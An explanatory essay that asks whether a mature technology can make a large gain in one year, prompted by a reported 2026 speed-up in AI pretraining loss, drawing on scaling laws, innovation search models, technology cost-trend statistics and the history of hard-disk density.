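# Whether a mature technology can make large gains in one year, and what that implies for AI training

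## What the question asks and how gains are measured

Technologies usually improve fast while they are new and slowly once they are old. The common explanation is that people find the easy improvements first, so each later gain takes more work. On this view, a mature technology, one that engineers have worked on and measured for many years with the same basic design, should not make a large gain within a single year. When one appears to, it is natural to suspect a cause other than better ideas, such as a bigger budget, several years of research reaching the product at once, or a quirk of measurement.

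In 2026 this became a practical question about artificial intelligence. Training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of writing. Pretraining is one of the oldest parts of the training process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the prediction errors of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the errors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they calculated that the errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

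People immediately disagreed about what this meant. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that public information largely explains the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" rather than definitely true. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which doubts this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining had never stopped improving and had merely become boring.

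### Old, slowing or near a limit

The question is difficult partly because "mature" can mean that a technology is old, that its progress is slowing, or that it is close to a limit set by physics or mathematics. A technology can be any one of these without the others. The hard disk was about thirty-five years old when its progress sped up. Jet airliners have hardly gained cruising speed since around 1960 because of fuel, noise and cost. Physics allows them to fly faster, as Concorde did when it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades. Turbo codes, a way of protecting signals against noise, were already within a decibel of the theoretical limit when their inventors first presented them in 1993.

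Only being near a limit rules out a large gain, and only in the quantity the limit applies to. A technology's age is only a rough sign of how much people have already searched for improvements. Slowing progress is ambiguous, because people may have run out of ideas, or those who had the ideas may have moved to other work.

Whether pretraining counts as mature depends on whether the test is age, slowing progress or closeness to a limit. OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model in 2018, which is long ago in AI but recent compared with the hard disk. Progress had certainly slowed at OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase points to how little pretraining changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nobody knows how close pretraining is to a limit, because nobody knows how predictable text is.

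It also helps to distinguish a technology from the field it serves. Lighting became several times more efficient when LEDs replaced incandescent bulbs, but the incandescent bulb itself had not improved, so such a jump is poor evidence about what mature technologies can do. The same distinction applies to language models. In Raschka's division of labour, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. Post-training now includes reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, so the field advanced quickly even though pretraining, its oldest technology,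 barely improved.

### Jumps and changes of slope

The simplest measure of speed is the annual percentage gain. Something that grows by 40% a year roughly doubles in two years, since 1.4 × 1.4 is 1.96. People tend to quote the doubling time instead when growth is faster. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

Doubling time and yearly growth can give quite different impressions of the same change. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half of the time. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, and later, from newer models, about every three and a half. *METR Time Horizons* puts the yearly growth at about 3.3 times for the first estimate and about 10 times for the second. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so one person can correctly describe the change as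 "twice as fast" and another as "three times as fast".

A trend can speed up in two ways. In a level jump, the technology makes a one-time gain above trend and then goes back to its old rate. In a slope change, the rate itself rises and stays higher. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, and at the moment when people most want to know, it is invisible. Take an index that has been rising by 10 points a year and then gains 30 in year 4:

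| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Level jump spread over two years | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 |

All three rows are identical in year 4. In year 5 the single level jump differs from the other two, but a jump that arrives in two instalments looks the same as a lasting change of rate until year 6. Real data are noisier, so telling the three cases apart takes longer.

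Statistics are of limited help here. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tried to test whether two joined lines fit the time horizons better than one, and a commenter objected that an extra parameter always improves the fit. A fair test has to penalize the extra parameter, and with only a dozen points the penalty is large. Jumps and slope changes can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with several sets of trend lines. A jump alone did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well.

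### How the unit can make or hide an acceleration

Suppose the price of a service starts at $100 and halves each year, to $50, $25 and then $12.50. Progress is slowing if we measure it in dollars, because the yearly saving shrinks from $50 to $12.50. But the same prices show progress accelerating if we measure how much service $100 buys, which rises from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

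Test scores distort a trend differently, because they cannot exceed 100%. A model that climbs from 50% to 73% to 88% gains fewer points the second time, yet each step multiplies its odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, converts scores using this kind of S-shaped curve, so the size of its points depends partly on a modelling choice. Time horizons can instead make later gains look larger when measured in minutes. METR's estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all previous AI progress on this measure, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings.

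A smooth conversion between units can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create a corner. A corner in the trend therefore needs some explanation other than the unit, provided that there are enough data points to distinguish it from a curve and that nobody built the scale by joining different tests end to end.

Measured gains also depend on what the test demands. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. Epoch built the fourth, which showed no speed-up, from WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason, according to Epoch, is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such constraints.

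### Loss, and what it is worth in compute

The standard measure for pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's text predictions. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka describes calculating the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then averaging the results. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

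Loss has a useful regularity. When developers train larger and larger models by one method, the loss tends to follow a formula known as a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, and C is the training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because text is not fully predictable. The constant A sets the size of the rest of the loss, L − E, which is the only part that can improve. The exponent a determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. If a is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts it by about 21%.

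Turning the formula around gives the price of an improvement. To get from a loss of L₁ to a lower loss of L₂ by the old method, a developer would have to multiply compute by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

Say the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and a is 0.1. The answer then depends heavily on the floor:

| Floor E | Reducible loss, before and after | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 1.7 |
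| 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 9.3 |
| 1.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 58 |

The same fall of 0.1 could correspond to less than a doubling of compute or more than a fiftyfold increase. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among four problems with the measure that Pachocki concedes. The table exaggerates the uncertainty for a company that can estimate E and a together from its own training runs, because a higher floor then comes with a larger exponent. If every row had to match the same observed slope at a loss of 2.0 (the slope of the row with a floor of 1.5), the multiples would range only from about 8 to about 11. Outsiders who see one loss figure per model, without the compute behind it, cannot narrow the range this way.

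Under this formula, the loss falls by less each period even when compute grows at a steady rate. With a floor of 1.5 and compute growing 9.3-fold in every period, for example, the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.9, then to 1.82, then to 1.76. A loss curve can therefore hide an acceleration in compute growth, but if the loss starts to fall faster, the conversion from compute to loss is not the cause.

Better methods enter the same calculation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The 2026 methods thus have a compute multiplier of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or a little over 3. Effective compute is training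 compute times all the multipliers gained since some reference date. In this example it grew tenfold, with a factor of 3 from the larger run and a little over 3 from better methods.

Published estimates of the normal pace are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, in which the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, or falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. A multiplier of 3 would therefore be ordinary for one year, and a multiplier of 10 would be unusual.

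The multiplier for a method can depend on the size of the training run, because many advances save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A company that enlarges its runs will therefore record a gain in method partly because it bought more chips. To remove this effect, Davidson proposes training with the 2026 methods on only the 2025 amount of compute, then asking how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result. In the example, they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which lowers the multiplier from a little over 3 to 2.5.

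Loss also misses some gains, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the article that made Anthropic's own loss curve public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the missed gains using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable reasoning models were improving. It is uncertain whether the proportion holds for the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, but models can plainly make real progress in what they can do during a year when loss stays flat.

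The other weak point is the text used to measure loss. OpenAI used its own code, and Ord objected that recent models train on more code than older ones did, which would lower their loss on that code without making them better predictors in general. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data are closely correlated across the open models. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than theirs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results. In their small training runs, better data had cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0 and better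 models by 3.7, so the changes in training data that make loss hardest to compare may also have improved pretraining most.

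## Low-hanging fruit in theory and in the record of many technologies

Economists have a simple model of why easy improvements run out. It treats each attempt at a better method as a random draw from a fixed pool of possible methods. Researchers keep the best method found so far, so a draw helps only if it beats every earlier one. John Muth used this model in 1986 to explain why manufacturing costs fall with experience. Samuel Kortum used a version of it in 1997 to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply.

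### Records become rarer but not always smaller

After n draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a new record is 1/n. The tenth draw has a 10% chance of setting a record and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 after 100 draws and only 7.5 after 1,000. A laboratory that makes 100 draws a year can expect about five records in its first year (counting the first draw), 0.7 in its second and 0.1 in its tenth.

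In this model, improvements become rare because each new idea has to beat a higher standard, not because anyone picks the easy ideas first. Real researchers probably do try the most promising ideas early, which would make the decline steeper. But a new instrument or scientific theory can add methods to the pool, and then the search partly starts again.

The size of the improvements is a separate matter. It depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good methods become scarcer than good ones. Suppose that the tail is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a draw better than x is proportional to x^(−k). If the best method so far has quality z, the chance that a new record exceeds some higher value y is

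P(X > y | X > z) = (z / y)^k

This formula depends only on the ratio of y to z, so the percentage gain from a new record doesn't depend on how good the old record was. For k greater than 1, the average new record is k/(k − 1) times the old one. With k = 5, the average new record is 1.25 times the old one, and one in 32 is at least double the old one, no matter how many records came before.

Other tails give quite different results. The table compares the Pareto tail with an exponential tail, in which each record adds the same absolute amount on average, and with a pool spread evenly below a ceiling of 1.5. The chosen numbers give all three the same average gain at the start.

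| Tail | Average gain when the best so far is 1.0 | When it is 1.4 | When it is 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Exponential | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| Ceiling at 1.5 | 25% | 4% | impossible |

Near the ceiling, an average record closes half the remaining gap, so gains shrink quickly. But early records look much the same in all three cases, so people who have seen only those can't tell how long large gains will remain possible.

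The model also gives the chance of a large gain in a single year. Say researchers have made n draws in the past and make m more this year. With a Pareto tail, having to beat the old record by a factor of c is as hard as having to beat the best of n·c^k earlier draws instead of n. The chance of improving on the old record by at least a factor of c is therefore

m / (m + n·c^k)

With k = 5 again, if this year's work adds 10% to all earlier attempts, the chance of any new record is 9% and the chance of a doubling is 0.3%. If this year's work equals everything done before, the chances are 50% and 3%. If it is ten times everything done before, they are 91% and 24%. In the model, these chances depend on how much the year adds to the search so far, and a technology's age matters only because old technologies usually have a lot of search behind them. An old technology that suddenly gets many more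 researchers, or much cheaper experiments, can therefore make a large gain in one year.

Over longer periods, the best method improves in proportion to N^(1/k), where N is the total number of draws. When k = 5, doubling it takes 32 times as many draws. At constant effort, a field that has been searching for ten years would need another 310 years. But if the total number of draws grows exponentially, the best method improves exponentially too, at 1/k of that rate. Research that doubles every decade would raise the best method by about 15% each decade indefinitely. New records would also arrive at a constant rate, which is how Kortum's model accounts for flat patent numbers.

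### More researchers for the same rate of progress

Chip research fits this pattern of growing effort and steady progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, fell by a factor of 18. Over 45 years, effort grew by an average of 6.6% a year and each researcher's contribution halved about every eleven years.

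Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. They took the usual measures of progress as advancing at their normal pace and calculated how much effort that took. Nintil, a blog on science and innovation, points out that they therefore didn't need to show that progress had slowed. Böeing and Hünermund later applied the same method to Germany and China and found similar results. Clancy reviews this work alongside other evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and broadly agrees.

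One objection is that dividing a steady rate by any growing number gives a falling ratio. The ratio measures something about ideas only if adding researchers speeds up progress, which some researchers doubt. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) models inventors as combining existing ideas into new designs, with each success adding to the stock of ideas they can combine. In this model, progress is exponential, and its rate depends on technical features, such as how strongly a product's components interact, rather than on the level of effort in the field. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites earlier work by Magee and others in which performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. However, patents are a rough measure of effort, and nobody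 has tested how fast chips would have improved if chip research had stayed at its 1971 size.

The simplest search model also fits Moore's law badly. If effort grows by 6.6% a year and density by 41%, the formulas above give a k of about 0.19. A new record would then arrive about once every sixteen years, and a typical one would be about forty times the previous record. Actual chips improved far more steadily. Chipmakers seem more likely to have improved many components at once, with each advance making others possible, than to have drawn from one fixed pool.

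Whichever model is right, ideas can become harder to find without progress slowing down. A field will keep its pace if its budget grows fast enough, and may speed up if its budget suddenly grows much faster. So when an old technology speeds up, the first thing to check is how much more work went into it.

### How steady the trends are

If easy improvements ran out quickly, costs should fall fast at first and then level off. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas for how costs fall on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For every technology, they fitted each formula to the data from before a past date and compared its forecasts with the actual costs after that date.

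Two old rules forecast costs well. Under Moore's law in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and with exponential growth the two rules are mathematically equivalent. So the data can't show whether progress comes with time or with effort. Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule based only on economies of scale, in which cost depends on each year's production. It forecast less well over short periods. They note that technologies with falling production would test this rule better, but their database contained hardly any.

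The forecasts were useful but imprecise. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. They projected 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much progress varies from year to year. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. Most of the remaining chemicals became cheaper by 1% to 11% a year, while the cost of transistors, computer memory and hard disks fell by 36% to 44%. Their model is a random walk with drift:

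y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Here y is the logarithm of cost and μ is the technology's usual yearly change, which is negative if the technology is improving. K, the standard deviation of the noise, tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the usual yearly improvement.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, these figures imply that it is fairly ordinary for a technology to improve at twice its usual pace for one year. For a technology that usually improves by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale (a cost reduction of nearly 10%), K is about 0.096. Twice the usual improvement is then about one standard deviation above average, so a year at least that good should happen about once in seven years. A year with at least three times the usual improvement should happen about once in 54 years.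 For a technology that usually improves by 0.50 a year, the corresponding rates are about once in nine years and once in 160.

Some of that variation comes from things other than better methods. The same calculation predicts that costs will rise in about one year in seven, although engineers rarely lose know-how. Costs also depend on raw material prices, and a few of the series are selling prices, which move with competition too. The base rates for real technical gains of this size should therefore be lower. The normal distribution is less reliable for much larger gains. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, but many of their series covered only 15 or 20 years, which is too short to observe events that happen once in a few centuries.

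In the random walk, noise accumulates, so a good year produces a lasting jump in level. Under the older way of fitting Moore's law, the technology would instead fall back towards a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better, especially over short periods. They also found that changes in one year tend to carry over partly into the next. A single good year should therefore often look like a jump spread over two years, which is hard to distinguish from a slope change.

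Farmer and Lafond report several clear changes in slope in their data, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. They also cite studies showing that computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about fifty years or less.

### S-curves and steps

Management theorists have often described technologies as following an S-curve. Performance improves slowly while engineers struggle with early problems, then quickly as more researchers and money come in, and finally very little as the technology approaches its limits. On this view, a mature technology is on the flat top of its curve.

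In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets. Most went through long periods without any improvement and then jumped, sometimes after they had seemed to level off, so a single smooth S-curve was not the normal pattern. With two colleagues, they later turned this finding into a model that forecasts how large each technology's next step will be and how long it will take to arrive. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes the model, which used the best performance of any product on sale each year, such as a printer's resolution or a lamp's light per watt, for 25 technologies in six markets.

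| Technology | Year of introduction | Average step | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 1879 | 12% | 19.7 |
| LED lamp | 1965 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 42% | 1.3 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 3.6 times | 10.8 |
| Inkjet printer | 1975 | 2.5 times | 2.2 |

They hid the last five years of data from each model and had it forecast them. Without information about competitors or the technology's history, the step model had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale. Three kinds of S-curve had errors of 0.27 to 0.31, and an exponential trend had 0.45. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, lower than every smooth curve, so the best product on the market often didn't improve over five years.

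The same technology can progress steadily when measured by cost and in steps when measured by the best product on sale. A cost figure averages over many products and many small changes in production, whereas the best product changes only when someone releases a better one.

Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with many earlier steps had shorter waits between steps, while the difference in step size was too small to distinguish from zero. The shorter waits may arise partly because technologies that improve often collect many steps. Still, the results don't fit the pattern expected if easy improvements went first, which is smaller steps after longer waits. Recently introduced technologies did improve faster than older ones, but that could come from the better tools and larger research budgets of recent decades rather than from the technologies' youth.

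Progress can also level off only at some firms or only for a time. Singh and colleagues cite Clayton Christensen, who found that components levelled off at particular firms while the technology as a whole did not, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that optical lithography, which prints circuits onto chips with light, had levelled off only temporarily. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends as many overlapping S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one slows. If so, one part of a technology can be exhausted while the whole keeps its pace. Progress would slow when the next method is late and speed up when several arrive together.

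### What counts as a large gain

Technologies improve at such different speeds that no single percentage can define a large gain for all of them. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces Benson and Magee's measured rates of improvement for 28 technologies, which range from 3% to 65% a year. The slowest would need about twenty years to match one year of improvement in the fastest.

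Singh and colleagues tried to extend such estimates to nearly everything people patent. They sorted about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into groups that serve the same function using the same body of knowledge, which gave them 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the patents. Hardly any of these had decades of performance data, so they predicted the rates from patent citations. Their measure, centrality, is high for a patent that lies on many of the citation paths connecting other inventions. They fitted its relation to speed on 30 technologies with measured rates:

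yearly rate ≈ e^(6.22·X − 4.97)

X is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates also include a small statistical correction. A technology with X = 0.5 would improve by about 15% a year, and each increase of 0.11 in X would double the rate. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a class of network management software.

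The extremes deserve little trust. A rate of 229% is far above any measured rate, and software has rarely had long performance records that could confirm it. In the earlier version of the method, centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The broad spread is more believable, since the measured rates themselves differ by a factor of about twenty. Because rates vary so widely between technologies, we should compare a technology with its own past.

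### How often progress jumps by decades

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. We would expect 610 now. If a new invention reaches 800, it is 190 units ahead of the trend, or 95 years of progress at the previous rate. The research group looked for jumps of more than ten years and more than a hundred years in 38 trends, and judged whether each trend had been clear enough beforehand for the jump to be convincing.

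AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends, and jumps of at least a hundred years' progress in 15. Only ten of the 63 events that produced jumps clearly produced one of a century or more, and another five clearly produced one of ten to a hundred years. The average trend had about one clear jump of a century or more per thousand years, but these jumps account for 14% of all the progress in the trends.

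The kind of measure made a large difference:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
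| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row helps explain why jumps happen. A builder willing to spend enough can sometimes set a record for height or size without a much better technique. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure, which had risen extremely slowly since the pyramids. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. Few people had been trying each year to build the largest possible object. By contrast, AI Impacts found no jumps of a century in the six trends where engineers competed directly on what customers wanted, but six trends are too few to establish a rule.

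Many of the other large jumps came from a new physical principle. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its previous trend in 1858, and nuclear weapons put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead. As with LEDs and incandescent bulbs, the field jumped without any improvement in the older technologies, sailing ships and chemical explosives. Some trends that stayed closer to one technology moved more evenly. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of optical fibre never jumped ahead by even ten years.

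A few jumps led to lasting increases in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new ceramic, yttrium barium copper oxide, raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts put the rate of improvement at 0.41 degrees a year before this and 5.7 after. The speed record for aircraft had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 jet beat it by a wide margin in 1956, and then rose by 129 a year. Both technologies were about half a century old or more by then. Their faster progress came with new materials and engines, and the data end too soon to show how long it lasted.

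The results also depend on the curve that researchers fit to past data, because fitting a straight line to a trend that was already bending upwards can make its normal growth look like a sudden acceleration. Measured against the usual straight or exponential trends, the tonnage of British warships jumped more than ten years ahead on eleven occasions. If researchers instead assume hyperbolic growth, which speeds up over time, the warships show no such jumps, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead falls from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

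Measuring jumps in years of normal progress makes them easy to find in slow trends and nearly impossible to find in fast ones. Ten years of progress is a gain of 10% at 1% a year, but a factor of 29 at 40% a year. For language model training methods, which improve by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, a ten-year jump would mean cutting the compute requirement by a factor of at least 59,000 at once. A tenfold cut in one year would be remarkable in AI, but it is only about two years of progress, so the rarity of the jumps that AI Impacts counted is almost no guide to how surprising it would be. The yearly variation that Farmer and Lafond measured is a better guide. It suggests that a year at double the normal pace needs no special explanation, while a year at several times the normal pace usually does.

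### How famous cases mislead

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as something like an upper bound. The search began partly with technologies that other people had called discontinuous, and the group's request for help, which Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, mentions a list of them. Several still failed the test. Penicillin produced no jump of ten years in deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin advanced the amount of cotton a worker could clean by only 10 to 25 years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, advanced image recognition by less than ten years, though the trend before it covered just two years.

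The large databases have a milder version of the problem. Nagy and colleagues included every cost series they could find that had at least ten years of data and measured the same kind of unit throughout. People tend to keep such records for technologies that survive and sell, so the databases probably contain too few technologies that stalled early or that nobody tried to improve.

Noise alone would produce many striking examples. A technology that improves by about 10% a year, with the variation that Farmer and Lafond found, has a 43% chance of improving at triple its usual rate in at least one year out of thirty. Among 53 such technologies, about 23 would have such a year. A writer could plausibly credit each of these years to a particular invention, even if none of the inventions was out of the ordinary.

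Hard disks, genome sequencing and integer programming software are well known partly because they improved unusually fast after years of slower progress. These examples can show that old technologies sometimes speed up, and what made it possible. To learn how often this happens, we would also need to count the technologies that had the same advantages but never sped up, and those rarely become famous.

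## Hard disks: faster progress after thirty-five years

A hard disk stores data as tiny magnetized patches on a spinning platter. A head on the end of an arm flies just above the surface, writing bits and reading them back. Engineers usually measure progress by areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch, because it largely determines how much a drive holds and what each byte costs. IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, while the best drives on sale in 2025 stored about 2.1 trillion.

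The rate of progress changed several times. The figures below for the early decades come from *2014*, a Computer History Museum page on density milestones, and those for the 1990s come from *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003). The figures for later years come from three IBM reviews: *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) and two sets of slides, both titled *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025 and 2026). Because the sources differ, the periods don't join up exactly.

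| Years | Growth per year | Bits per square inch at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 780,000 |
| 1971–1990 | 25–30% | 107 million |
| 1991–1997 | 60% | about 2 billion |
| 1997–2002 | about 100% | about 70 billion |
| 2003–2011 | 39% | 750 billion |
| 2011–2024 | 7% | 1.8 trillion |
| 2024–2025 | 18% | 2.1 trillion |

Until 1990, hard disks followed the expected pattern of fast progress and then slower progress. Progress then sped up twice, and at its fastest, density roughly doubled every year, when the technology was more than forty years old. By 2002, disks were at least thirty times denser than the trend of the 1970s and 1980s would have made them. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Given the yearly variation that Farmer and Lafond measured in costs, a technology that usually improves by 25% a year would improve by 60% in a single year about once a decade, but would have less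 than a one-in-a-thousand chance of averaging 60% over six years.

### Why the old head held density back

Until 1990, every hard disk used an inductive head, a coil of wire around a magnetic core, for both writing and reading. To write, the drive sends a current through the coil, which magnetizes the disk beneath it. To read, the drive measures the voltage produced when magnetized patches of the disk pass the coil and change the magnetic flux through it. Christopher Bajorek, who managed much of IBM's later work on heads, explains in *Magnetoresistive (MR) Heads and the Earliest MR Head-Based Disk Drives* that this voltage is proportional to the flux from each bit, the number of turns in the coil and the speed of the disk. Smaller bits give less flux, and there are practical limits to how far more turns or a faster disk can make up for it.

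*The future of magnetic data storage technology*, written by Thompson and Best at IBM in 2000, describes most of the disk's progress as shrinking. If engineers halve every dimension and keep the surface moving at the same speed, they get four times as many bits per square inch. The flux from each bit falls to a quarter, but the bit passes in half the time, so the voltage halves. The electronics have to handle twice the range of frequencies, which raises random noise by a factor of about 1.4. If nothing else improves, the ratio of signal to noise falls to about 35% of what it was. That drop would take about six years if density grew 25% a year, and about three years at 60%.

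### What magnetoresistance changed

A magnetoresistive (MR) head reads with a tiny resistor whose resistance changes in a magnetic field. The drive passes a current through the resistor and detects the bits from changes in voltage. The signal doesn't depend on the speed of the disk, and it can be much larger than an inductive head's. The size of the signal depends on the percentage by which the resistance changes, which was about 5% when Lord Kelvin discovered the effect in 1856.

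In 1988 Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered giant magnetoresistance (GMR), which occurs in a stack of very thin layers, alternately magnetic and non-magnetic. Current flows more easily when neighbouring magnetic layers point the same way than when they point opposite ways. Bajorek puts the change in resistance at about 10%. *IBM Deskstar 16GP (14GXP)*, an account of the first drive with a GMR head, makes a much larger claim, that the head was at least ten times as sensitive as earlier MR heads. Later "tunnelling" heads, which have an insulating barrier in the stack, change their resistance by well over 100%.

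IBM had started work on MR heads in 1969. It sold them in hand-held price-tag readers in 1975 and in tape drives in 1984, but didn't get them into a disk drive until 1990. GMR took nine years to get from discovery to product, and tunnelling heads took about thirty. So the fast progress of the 1990s drew partly on decades of known improvements that nobody had yet built into a product, which then reached customers over a few years.

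### The rest of the drive had to improve too

Storage density didn't jump as soon as the new head went on sale. According to the Computer History Museum's *1990*, IBM's first drive with an MR head stored 107 million bits per square inch, and its second, a year later, stored 132 million. That 23% gain was no better than the old trend. The higher rate became clear only as later drives made fuller use of the head.

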